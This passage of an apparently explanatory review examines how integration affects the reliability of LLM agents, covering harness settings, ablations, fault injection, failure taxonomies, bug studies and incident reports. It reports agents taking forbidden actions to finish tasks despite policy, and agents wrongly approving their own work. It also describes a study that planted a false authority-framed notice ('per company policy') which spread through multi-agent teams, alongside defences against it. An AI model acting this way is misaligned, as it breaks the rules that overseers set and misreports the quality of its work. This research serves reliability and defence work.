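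OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with the benchmark's official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of dropping them, its model GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

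OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning retained, so the official harness had removed reasoning that the model had been trained to use. OpenAI chose the settings and tested its own model, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are independent evidence that the combination of retained reasoning and compaction matters. Neither comparison shows how much each contributed to the gain.

Comparisons between models can mislead for the same reason. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the difference reflected both a better model and a better harness.

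The ARC-AGI-3 comparison is an unusually direct test of integration because the model and games stayed the same while the interface between successive steps changed. One interface made each step depend more on the previous ones. This raised the score in this case, but it could also preserve a mistaken belief about a game's rules. The published scores don't show how much results varied between repeated attempts at the same game.

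### Removing one component at a time

In most ablations, removing a component lowers performance. *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) studied an agent that checks factual statements in two databases. Accuracy fell by about 6 points without memory, by 9.2 and 14.5 points without its planning step, and by 11.4 and 13.1 points without tools for searching Wikipedia and the web.

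This doesn't establish that more components are generally better, because researchers usually test the parts of a system they have chosen to publish and have probably already discarded parts that didn't help.

A component may also help with only some tasks. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026) removed the part of a simulated household robot's software that checks progress and recovers from failures. On tasks designed to test recovery, success fell from 39.2% to 27.7% in one simulator and from 65.4% to 21.5% in the other. On routine tasks, success stayed about the same or rose slightly. The component's effect on the overall average therefore depends on how often something goes wrong in the test, and it could look useless if nothing does.

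A component can affect safety without changing average success. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), removing a check that approved actions before they ran left task completion unchanged, but the agent broke policy more often. The model sometimes took a forbidden action to finish a task even though the policy was in its instructions. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) removed checks that blocked invalid actions, and 16 tasks fell to the worst possible score. In 12 of them, an action that a removed check would have flagged caused the failure. When the researchers instead hid the agent's memory of earlier steps, the number of tasks in which it repeatedly looked up things it already knew rose from 14 to 48.

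Other components mainly save time. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on biology software, using a separate working copy of the code for each experiment. Without separate copies, its success rate didn't change, but the work took 78.5 minutes instead of 45.2 because the agent could no longer run experiments in parallel and had to clean up between them.

### Separating a component from its connections

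Removing a monitor takes away both the monitoring and its connections, so the change in score measures their combined effect. The result also depends on the other components present. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats an ablation as evidence about the tested configuration and recommends testing combinations of components that might interact.

Take a rebooking agent that succeeds on 80% of trips when it has both a monitor and a retry procedure. Without the monitor, it doesn't know when to retry. Without the retry procedure, it detects failures but can't correct them. It might succeed on 60% of trips in either case, and also on 60% with neither component. Removing each component separately costs 20 points, which could suggest that the two contribute 40 points in total, but together they contribute only 20. If $s_{11}$ is the success rate with both components, $s_{10}$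 and $s_{01}$ are the rates with one, and $s_{00}$ is the rate with neither, their interaction is

$$I = s_{11} - s_{10} - s_{01} + s_{00}$$

Here $I = 80 - 60 - 60 + 60 = 20$ points. Neither component raises the score alone, so the whole benefit comes from combining them. A study that removes only one component at a time never measures $s_{00}$, so it can't calculate $I$. For example, *Harness^2* (2026) raised an agent's average score from 72.4 to 80.8 with improved prompts, skills and scripts. Removing any one group lowered the score, but the paper states that this does not show the effects are additive.

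Researchers get closer to measuring integration when they keep a function and change how it connects to the others. *AblateCell* merged the planner and the executor into one agent. Success fell from 88.9% to 65.4%, and the cost of model calls rose by 55%. Dividing the work made that system more reliable, whereas it made Yang and Shi's customer-service team less reliable. The merged agent had trouble managing its context, so the benefit of dividing the work may come partly from giving each component less to read.

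The way a tool is presented to a model can matter as much as having the tool. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) removed the layer that let an agent call tools in ordinary language, so the agent had to use the raw technical specifications. One measure of the agent's performance fell from 0.44 to 0.06.

*Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) suggests that a badly maintained memory can be worse than none. The full system had a memory of past attempts and a map of how tasks usually proceed, and it scored 83.09 on average. Disabling the memory lowered the score to 77.34, and disabling the map lowered it to 79.50. Keeping both but replacing the specialised procedure for updating them with a generic one lowered it more, to 73.38. The generic procedure affected the map as well as the memory, so the experiment doesn't isolate the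 damage from poor memories. It does show that an agent can keep both stores of information and still do worse because of what another component writes to them.

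## Experiments that repeat tasks and inject faults

Removing a component shows what an agent loses without it, but agents also fail in normal use, with every component present. An agent may handle the same request differently on two days, or its search tool may return a late, incomplete or false reply. Researchers measure the variation by repeating a task under identical conditions. They study bad replies through fault injection, tracking how far an error spreads and whether the agent recovers.

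### Five attempts at the same task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University repeated tasks and injected faults in tests of 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. (Some summaries, including Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, use the count of 14 from an earlier version of the paper.) The agents answered 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also served simulated airline customers in 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

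Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero for the models that allowed it. The remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding errors that vary with server load.

If an agent succeeds in a share $p_1$ of its runs on the first task, $p_2$ on the second and so on, its outcome consistency over $T$ tasks is

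$$C = \frac{(2p_1-1)^2 + (2p_2-1)^2 + \dots + (2p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

A pass-or-fail result with success rate $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $(2p-1)^2$. A task therefore scores 1 if every run ends the same way, and 0 if exactly half succeed.

Suppose the rebooking agent has an 80% chance of handling a particular cancellation correctly. Its score is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. In five attempts, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. The agent would look nearly perfect to a developer who counts any success as a pass, even though an airline with five such cancellations should expect it to mishandle one on average.

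An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the score does not measure capability. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* results page reports an outcome consistency of 0.761 on the airline tasks, with an accuracy of only 20.5%. Using only five runs also raises the score on average, because five runs often agree by luck. For example, a true success rate of 80% produces a measured score of about 0.49.

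Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The change in order can be harmless, but it can matter a great deal, for example when a rebooking agent pays before reading the fare rules.

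In recent models, especially Anthropic's, stated confidence came closer to the actual success rate. Recent models also broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the violations, so these counts also contain errors. The agents improved less at predicting which tasks they would fail, with gains on τ-bench but no clear improvement on GAIA. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every booking and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the traveller choose which bookings to check.

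These results don't show how much of the unreliability comes from integration, because Rabanser and colleagues never ran the same model and tasks in two harnesses. Even the difference between the benchmarks is hard to interpret, because the harness changed along with the tasks. The team acknowledges that other harnesses could give qualitatively different results.

### Putting faults between components

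*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) says researchers inject faults because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to reproduce in a live system. Engineers first used the method on computer hardware and later on networks of software services. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies fault injection to agents and traces one branch of the method to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that deliberately caused failures in the company's live systems.

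The usual tool for injecting faults into an agent is an interceptor, software that sits at an interface and can delay, change or block what passes through. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) put interceptors in the same places in five multi-agent systems without changing the agents' logic. The interceptors could delay one agent's reply to another by about 15 seconds, send a task to the wrong agent, or add an oversized response to a model's context.

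Fault injection needs repeated runs too. If an agent normally succeeds 80% of the time, one failure after an injected fault is very weak evidence that the fault caused it. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore ran each of its 218 tasks 8 to 13 times without a fault, and 15 to 25 times with two flipped bits in one of the model's weights.

Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into calls with a probability of 0.2. They divided each agent's accuracy with faults by its accuracy without them, and capped the ratio at 1. Most models scored close to 1. They did about as well when the team changed the format of the data and tools without changing the meaning. For example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and a departure at 14:00:00 became one at 2:00 PM. Such changes are common when a supplier updates its software, so this result is encouraging for one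 kind of integration problem.

Rewording the user's instructions did more damage. A model wrote five versions of each task with the typos and abbreviations of real users, and several models did markedly worse on GAIA, though most recent ones coped on τ-bench. This may be because τ-bench's airline agent has few tools, so it often takes the same action even when it slightly misreads a request, whereas misreading a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search.

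The test of tool faults was milder than the figure of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the injector itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before it returns an error. The share of calls in which the agent would meet a fault is then

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

Over ten calls, an agent would have about a 19% chance of meeting at least one fault. If every injected fault had reached it, the chance would have been 89%.

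The faults were also easy to notice. Nine in ten were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or lost connections, all of which produce an explicit error. The rest were truncated, malformed or empty replies. None was a complete, well-formed reply with a wrong value, such as an arrival time in the wrong time zone. The near-perfect scores show that current agents cope with occasional failures that are easy to notice.

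### Following one false statement through a team

A false statement triggers no error message, so an agent may accept it and pass it on. Kim and colleagues estimated this kind of spread indirectly, from token counts. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and recorded which agents relied on it. They tested six multi-agent frameworks: two in which the agents work in a chain, two in which they all exchange messages, and two with a central orchestrator.

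They modelled the spread like an infection. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ relies on the false statement in round $t$. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\, s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The product covers every agent $j$ whose messages agent $i$ reads. Here $\beta$ is the chance that one message from an agent that relies on the statement persuades the reader, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the statement after accepting it. For teams in which everyone exchanges messages, the fitted $\beta$ was 0.37, so three messages from agents that rely on the statement would persuade a reader in the same round $1 - 0.63^3$, or 75%, of the time. The fitted $\delta$ was at most 0.025 for every arrangement, so agents hardly ever dropped the statement once they had accepted it.

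Xie and colleagues use this model to predict that a small error should grow at first if $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$, where $\rho(A)$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents read from which. They call this warning sign a heuristic. In a strictly one-way chain, $\rho(A)$ is zero, so the test never predicts growth, even though an error can travel from one end of the chain to the other.

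In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even where some agents were reviewers. In the two frameworks with an orchestrator, an error that started with the orchestrator reached the whole team, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached only 10% or 16% of it. Likewise, a wrong deadline in the rebooking agent's orchestrator would affect every other component, whereas one in the seat search might affect no others.

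These figures are close to a worst case, because Xie and colleagues put the notice in the first agent's system instructions, which models usually obey. When they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely affected the final result, except in the MetaGPT framework on problems with strict logical steps, where it did so 46.7% of the time. But when they added a phrase such as "per company policy", the claim corrupted 85% to 100% of results in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

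Accidental errors seldom come with a forged endorsement, but some carry real authority. The replaced maintenance procedure in the example from Pan and colleagues was once official, and its wording would have given an agent no sign that it was outdated. CrewAI's result is also informative because LangGraph reached 100% with the same arrangement of an orchestrator and workers. Whether an error spreads evidently depends on much besides which agents communicate with each other.

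Xie and colleagues then added a governance layer to stop it. The layer intercepts each message, splits it into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It returns contradictions to the sender for correction. Depending on the setting, it marks uncertain claims as unverified or checks them against a knowledge base. In the setting that used the fewest tokens, 89% of final results were free of the planted error, compared with 32% when each agent only reviewed its own message before sending it. That setting used about 1.7 times as many tokens per successful task and took 1.6 times as long. The strictest setting reached 94%, with 4.5 times the tokens.

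The 32% averages very different results. Self-review kept out plain false claims in 73% to 100% of tasks but disguised ones in only 1% to 19%, so most of the improvement is on deliberately deceptive claims. The layer also used a knowledge base that the researchers built, and a real agent may have no trusted source that covers a given claim.

Still, the added layer clearly made the system more reliable, and an ablation suggests that detecting errors would not have been enough. With no defence, only 2.2% of results were free of the error. When the layer could detect errors but not block messages or send them back, the figure was 3.1%, although the system used almost five times as many tokens. Blocking alone was not enough either. Another defence, AGrail, kept the error out of 79% of results, but only 11% of tasks ended with a result that was both usable and free of the error.

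### Valid format, damaged evidence

Many checks are much simpler than this governance layer. They test only whether an output has the right format, such as containing every required field, so that the next program can parse it. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) examined what such a check misses. The study used 60 cases based on consumer complaints about financial companies, with four versions of the evidence for each: an undamaged baseline, one that had lost details through compression, one with parts missing, and one with conflicting information.

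The model GLM-5.2 processed every version in three stages. It made a decision, audited it, and then, in a stage called escalation, was supposed to recover from any problem. The table gives the percentage of outputs that parsed correctly at each stage and the percentage that Rahman counted as successful.

| Evidence | Decision parsed | Audit parsed | Escalation parsed | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
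| Undamaged | 51% | 52% | 42% | Same as parsed |
| Compressed | 85% | 80% | 72% | 0% at every stage |
| Parts missing | 58% | 68% | 53% | 0% at every stage |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% | 0% at every stage |

A monitor that checked only the format would have reported that the system worked better with damaged evidence. Checking only the format is likely to lead to silent failures, in which every component appears to work but the output is wrong.

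The experiment is weaker evidence about how often this happens, because Rahman tested only one model in one run. About half the outputs failed to parse even with undamaged evidence, which left plenty of room for improvement. When parts of the evidence were missing, the increases were small enough to be due to chance.

Some of Rahman's zeros may be cases in which the model correctly declined to approve a decision based on bad evidence. An output counted as successful only if it parsed and the model itself judged it valid. No person or independent program checked the answers. A rule like this would record a failure when an agent rightly refuses to book because the passport number is missing.

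In the later stages, all 141 parseable audits of damaged evidence reported the damage, though six also gave what Rahman's scoring counts as false assurance. None of the 112 parseable escalation outputs recovered from the damage. Rahman did not test whether retrieving the missing evidence or asking a person would have helped. Even a perfect detector cannot repair the result if the next attempt works from the same damaged evidence, as with a retry that reads the same wrong date from memory.

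### How injected faults differ from real ones

Fault injection measures the chance $q_f$ that an agent fails when fault $f$ occurs. In use, the fault occurs at some rate $r_f$, so travellers experience failures from it at a rate of $r_f q_f$. A fault that occurs in one in 10,000 bookings and ruins half of them causes one failure in 20,000 bookings, while a fault that occurs in one in ten bookings and ruins 5% of them causes one in 200. Because the researcher chooses how often to inject the fault, the experiment does not measure how often it occurs in use.

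A fixed fault rate can also make long tasks look fragile. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies its fault rate to each step. At a rate of 10%, a two-step task has a 19% chance of at least one fault and a ten-step task has a 65% chance, even if the agent handles each fault equally well in both. The study used the same set of random seeds for every system, so the comparison is fair, but the fault rate may still be unrealistic.

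Real faults also tend to occur in clusters. An injector usually adds faults to each call at random, so a retry a second later has a good chance of working, whereas during a real outage it would probably fail too. When a storm closes an airport, for example, thousands of travellers rebook at once, and the search tool slows down just as the agent has to find a new flight.

The severity of the faults researchers choose to inject also affects the result. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of faults in cloud software, points out that a change that stops a service from starting tests something different from a small defect that lets the service run and pass on inconsistent data. Crashes and timeouts are easy to inject and score, but to inject a plausible wrong answer, a researcher has to know the right one and write a false version that fits the task. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators*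 evaluates such answers separately from its detectable faults because they are valid in form and raise no ordinary error.

Finally, researchers can inject faults only at connections they know about. If the rebooking agent's monitor and planner share a memory, researchers could make any number of searches fail without discovering that dependency. Putting a wrong date in the memory would expose it, but they would have to think of testing the memory.

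## What collections of traces, bug reports and incidents show

Researchers also collect failures and sort them by type, because past failures can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to test for. Some collections consist of traces, which are full logs of an agent's messages and tool calls during a run. Others consist of bug reports, in which users or developers describe software defects, or incident reports, which describe how a system failed in use and what its operators found when they investigated.

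### Fourteen failure modes in multi-agent traces

Kim and colleagues based their error counts on MAST, the best-known classification of this kind. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by studying more than 150 traces from five multi-agent systems, without starting from a list of expected failures. They identified 14 failure modes in three groups.

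Specification failures come from a system's design or from agents that ignore their instructions. In one trace, ChatDev was asked for a Wordle game with a new word every day but wrote one with a fixed list of words. ChatDev simulates a software company, with agents that play roles such as programmer and reviewer.

Inter-agent misalignment covers coordination failures. In one trace, an agent that operated a phone app knew the required username format but did not tell its supervisor, and the supervisor did not ask. They kept trying to log in with the wrong username until the task failed.

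Verification failures occur when a system stops too early or checks its work badly. For example, ChatDev wrote a chess program that passed review because it compiled, although nobody had tested whether it followed the rules of chess.

Such labels are useful only if different people assign them in the same way. Cemri and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

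Here $p_o$ is how often two annotators agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters when failures are rare. If two annotators each mark a failure in 10% of traces at random, they agree on 82% of traces, but their kappa is zero. The three MAST annotators began with a kappa of 0.24 on five traces. They then rewrote, split and merged the failure definitions, and reached 0.88 in a study of 15 traces.

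The published dataset, *MAD*, contains 1,642 traces from seven systems, far more than experts could read closely. Cemri and colleagues therefore used a language model to label them, and its labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77. The 0.88 measures agreement between people on a small sample, not the accuracy of the labels in the whole dataset.

The relative sizes of the groups are less certain than the groups themselves. In the April 2025 version of the paper, one diagram attributes 42% of failures to specification, 37% to misalignment and 21% to verification, while another gives 37%, 31% and 31%. A developer using these figures to decide what to fix first might therefore give verification a different priority depending on the diagram.

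Cemri and colleagues also raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4 percentage points with clearer role descriptions, and by 15.6 with a change to its architecture. These gains are better evidence than the labels that design matters, because they come from changing the design. But ChatDev had solved only a third of its tasks in the main comparison, so a gain of 15.6 points would still leave it failing about half. They conjecture that better models alone will not solve these problems. Their main comparison used GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now several generations old, so the conjecture needs testing again.

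A label shows that a failure mode occurred in a run, but not that it caused the run to fail. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, look for the decisive error, the earliest action whose correction would have reversed the failure. Suppose the rebooking agent forgets the aisle seat, corrects the mistake, and then books the wrong day. Both mistakes are in the trace, but only the wrong day is decisive. On a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, the best automatic methods identified the decisive step about 15% of the time in traces of ten steps, and almost never in traces of nearly 100.

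### Errors in debates that succeed

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, by Pitre, Hou and colleagues (October 2026), presents a taxonomy of failures in a narrower kind of system, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They ran 7,300 tasks, of which 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and classified the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round.

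Recovery failures, in which agents do not correct a mistake despite having seen a better answer or useful evidence, appeared in 94.9% of these debates. Consensus failures, such as agreeing before anyone has checked the evidence, appeared in 83.4%. These percentages are not comparable with MAST's 21% or 31% for verification, because MAST reports each group's share of all labels, which add up to 100%. Pitre and colleagues count the debates in which an error appears, and one debate can contain several.

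They also examined 500 debates that ended in the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. The table compares these debates with failed ones and excludes programming tasks.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
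| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, so a study of failed debates alone might have mistaken them for the cause of failure. Pitre and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether agents recover from mistakes. This is partly true by definition, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer must contain an error that nobody corrected. The labelling may also exaggerate the difference between the two groups, because a framing is easier to call wrong when the labeller knows that the answer was wrong. The taxonomy's labels for failed debates came from summaries of what had gone wrong, while the model that labelled successful debates did not know how they had ended.

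The comparisons of different designs on the same questions are stronger evidence. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct answer that only a minority of agents supported.

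The categories in a taxonomy also depend on the systems that researchers study. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that keep private records and may act for different people, as when a traveller's agent deals with an airline's. Some of its failure modes have no counterpart in MAST, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed capability. Three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, require a process that all the agents share, so they do not arise in these systems.

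### Bugs in the software that joins components

Unlike traces, which come from tasks that researchers choose, bug reports come from people who were trying to use the software. Bug studies are older than language-model agents. Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, searched 16,851 code changes in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, and sorted 499 bugs into 13 root causes and 20 symptoms, across 18 categories of component. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* later examined 1,331 bug fixes in the same two projects.

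*An Empirical Study of Bugs in Modern LLM Agent Frameworks* (2026) examines 998 bug reports from CrewAI and LangChain, two widely used libraries for building language-model agents. Zhu, Wu and colleagues started with 2,773 reports, kept those that the maintainers had labelled as bugs, and removed documentation errors and other unsuitable cases.

The two most common causes of bugs involved the libraries' APIs, the commands through which other software uses them. In 33% of cases, a developer had misunderstood how the library worked, and in 22%, a change to the library had broken an assumption in existing agents. Both are interface problems, but they arise more between a library and the developers who use it than between parts of an agent, such as its planner and memory. Failures to pass information between agents caused only 2% of the bugs.

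These shares also depend on how researchers divide the causes. Zhu and colleagues' expanded analysis covers 5,669 bug reports from five frameworks and uses 22 causes instead of 15. In a sample of those reports, the same two causes accounted for only 26%, and misconfiguration became the largest single cause at 19%.

Symptoms differed less between the two studies. Of the 998 bugs, 78% made the software behave incorrectly while it kept running, and 10% crashed it. In the larger study's sample, the figures were 76% and 5.5%. In an earlier study of deep-learning libraries, which train and run neural networks, 51.4% of bugs caused crashes. Developers who rely on crashes to find bugs in agents will therefore miss most of the bugs that people report.

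The connection between an agent framework and its language models seems to be a weak point. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examined 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks and found the most in the layer that handles this connection. Only 47% of the fixes in that layer included a test, so later changes could bring many of the bugs back unnoticed.

Some bugs depend on both sides of that connection. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examines reports from four projects, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, for bugs that occur only when a particular model response makes the harness react abnormally. Suppose the rebooking agent's model replies "none" when it needs no more tools, and the harness looks for a tool called "none". The reply is reasonable and the lookup works as written, so an engineer would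 have to examine them together to understand the failure.

A bug in a shared library can also affect many agents at once. *A Characterization Study of Bugs in LLM Agent Workflow Orchestration Frameworks*, which analyses 1,026 bugs from three libraries, warns that such bugs can spread to the applications built on those libraries. Two agents with different models may therefore fail together if both run on the same library.

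Many failures have little to do with models or agent design. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 705 failures reported by users of the open-source models DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. According to a later review of their work, 45.7% came from the environment and infrastructure rather than from defects in the models. This share is probably higher than it would be for a model hosted by a company, because people who run a model themselves have to install and configure it. Still, it shows that even a system with a single model depends on much other software.

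### Silent failures in 150 incidents

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) covers 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components. Of these, 97 came from public records of open-source projects and 53 from unnamed companies. Every incident had a documented cause and had either affected users or alerted an engineer on call. The paper identifies 23 failure modes in five categories: retrieval (25% of incidents), generation (21%), tools (19%), orchestration (19%) and integration (16%).

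One company's system answered questions from its own documents. An embedding model converted each document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and did the same with each question. The retriever then chose the documents whose vectors $d$ were closest in direction to the question's vector $q$, as measured by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}$$

In one incident, a scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a newer embedding model, while the system still used the old model to embed questions. The two models represent meanings differently, so comparing their vectors no longer identified the relevant documents. Both models produce vectors of the same length by default, so the mismatch was not visible in the format. The average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the retriever still returned the usual number of documents, and the generator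 wrote fluent answers from them. This continued for nine days, until a user complained.

According to Paul and Nandy, 51% of the incidents were silent failures of this sort. These took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. A system that answers 1,000 questions a day could give about 4,200 bad answers before anyone notices a silent failure, while a crash would affect about eight questions.

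Both the 51% and the 4.2 days may be too low, because the collection cannot include silent failures that nobody has noticed. The categories are also unclear. Paul and Nandy separately report that 22% of incidents involved outputs with a valid format but a wrong meaning, which sound like silent failures. But they say only 11% of incidents showed more than one of their three general patterns, so they must have left at least half of the wrong-meaning cases out of the silent group.

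Some of Paul and Nandy's technical explanations are doubtful. In another incident, a measure of answer quality fell from 0.82 to 0.59 for eleven days after an index rebuild. They say the rebuild changed how the system normalised its vectors, which shifted the cosine similarities. If normalising means scaling every vector to the same length, it could not have shifted them, because cosine similarity already divides by length. The explanation would work if the rebuild had also changed the vectors' directions, or if the retriever had actually ranked documents by the dot product $q \cdot d$.

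They also describe a confidence threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between a Python program and a TypeScript one. The threshold then supposedly failed an equality check, and the system dropped 23% of its results. Both languages normally store such numbers in double precision, where neighbouring values near 0.85 are about $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ apart. These two numbers differ by only $10^{-17}$ and are stored as the same value, so the check would have passed. Something else may have caused the loss, but the company is anonymous, so outsiders can't examine its records.

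### A trial of five defences

Paul and Nandy then built a system with six components: a question router, a retriever, a reranker, a generator, a tool executor and an orchestrator. They injected one fault for each of their 23 failure modes and ran 100 trials of each, with and without each defence.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Stops calling a component after repeated errors and supplies a fallback | Faults reached 0.4 components on average, instead of 3.8 |
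| Quality gate | Scores an output before it goes further | Caught 73% of silent failures |
| Isolation | Gives each component its own memory and usage limits | Faults affected 28% of concurrent requests, instead of 78% |
| Semantic validator | Checks whether a value or answer makes sense | Caught 81% of errors that had a valid format |
| Typed interface | Enforces exact data types between components | Eliminated 92% of integration failures |

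With three or more defences, the average recovery time fell from 28.7 minutes to 8.4. Each defence adds to the system, so the trial supports the view that extra components can improve reliability when they contain or detect faults. One quality gate required the retrieved documents to have an average similarity of at least 0.62. A similar gate would probably have caught the re-indexing error on the first day, when the average dropped to 0.41. The overhead was moderate. Quality gates added a median of 120 milliseconds per request, and isolation raised peak memory use by 18%.

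The size of these benefits is much less certain outside the trial. Paul and Nandy tested only one architecture, and compared the defences with a system that had monitoring but not even ordinary retries. They acknowledge both limits, and that their company incidents came from only a few organisations. They also designed the faults from the same taxonomy as the defences, so the trial provides little evidence about faults that nobody anticipated. They give no false-alarm rate for the gates and validators, so a developer cannot tell how many good answers these would block.

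The recovery times suggest that the trial did not capture part of the problem. Even without the defences, the system recovered in about half an hour, whereas operators in the real incidents took days just to notice a silent failure.

Paul and Nandy conclude that as such systems become more complex, "the failure surface grows faster than linearly", but they did not measure this growth. Their test system always had six components, and they did not compare incident rates in smaller and larger systems.

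### From collected failures to failure rates

In several collections, agents often produce wrong results without crashing, and many faults involve assumptions in one part about another. These findings are not fully independent, because nearly every study of agent bugs described here, including Paul and Nandy's, covers CrewAI or LangChain, and some of the same reports may appear in several collections. Paul and Nandy also recorded a "failing component boundary" for every incident, so it is unsurprising that the failures they report occur at boundaries.

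None of the collections shows how often agents fail in ordinary use. Bug reports and incident reports omit the successful runs needed to calculate a failure rate. Suppose one airline's agent handles 1,000 cancellations and another's handles 100,000, and each airline reports 100 failures, 60 of them at interfaces. The two collections would look identical, although the first agent fails on 10% of cancellations and the second on 0.1%.

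Trace studies count successes as well as failures, but on tasks that researchers selected. The systems that Cemri and colleagues compared failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, but the benchmarks differed, so these rates cannot be used to rank the systems by reliability. The failure rate of about 49% that Pitre and colleagues reported also depends on the questions and models they chose.

Uneven reporting can also distort the mix of failures. If operators record 90% of crashes but only 30% of silent failures, a collection split equally between the two would come from a population in which 75% of failures were silent.

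A failure mode can become less common while its share of failures rises. Pitre and colleagues found that consensus errors made up a larger proportion of the errors in failed debates when agents had tools, although retrieval made every kind of error, including consensus errors, less frequent overall.

Counting successful runs can also change which errors seem most important. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to both failed and successful runs. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, the agent wrongly approved its own work in 94% of failed runs, but also in 50% of successful ones. With Gemini-3-Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%. If half of each model's runs failed, about 65% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs with this error would be failures, compared with 83% of Gemini-3-Flash's. The error therefore predicts failure better for Gemini-3-Flash, even though it is more common in GPT-OSS-120B's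 failed runs.

To learn whether integration complexity causes failures, researchers would also need simpler systems for comparison, but Paul and Nandy included only systems with at least two interacting AI components. If a company had replaced its retriever and generator with a single model that answered from memory, the re-indexing error could not have happened, but the model might have given more wrong answers every day.

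## Case reports from a spacecraft and self-driving cars

Collections of failures reduce each one to a label or two, whereas investigators who study a single failure can sometimes test whether a different design would have prevented it. Spacecraft and self-driving cars provide some of the best-documented cases because they record what their components did and outside investigators examine their failures.

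### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let an AI system called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched seven months earlier to test 12 new technologies. Engineers on the ground usually write a timed list of commands for everything a spacecraft does. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, and worked out the commands on board.

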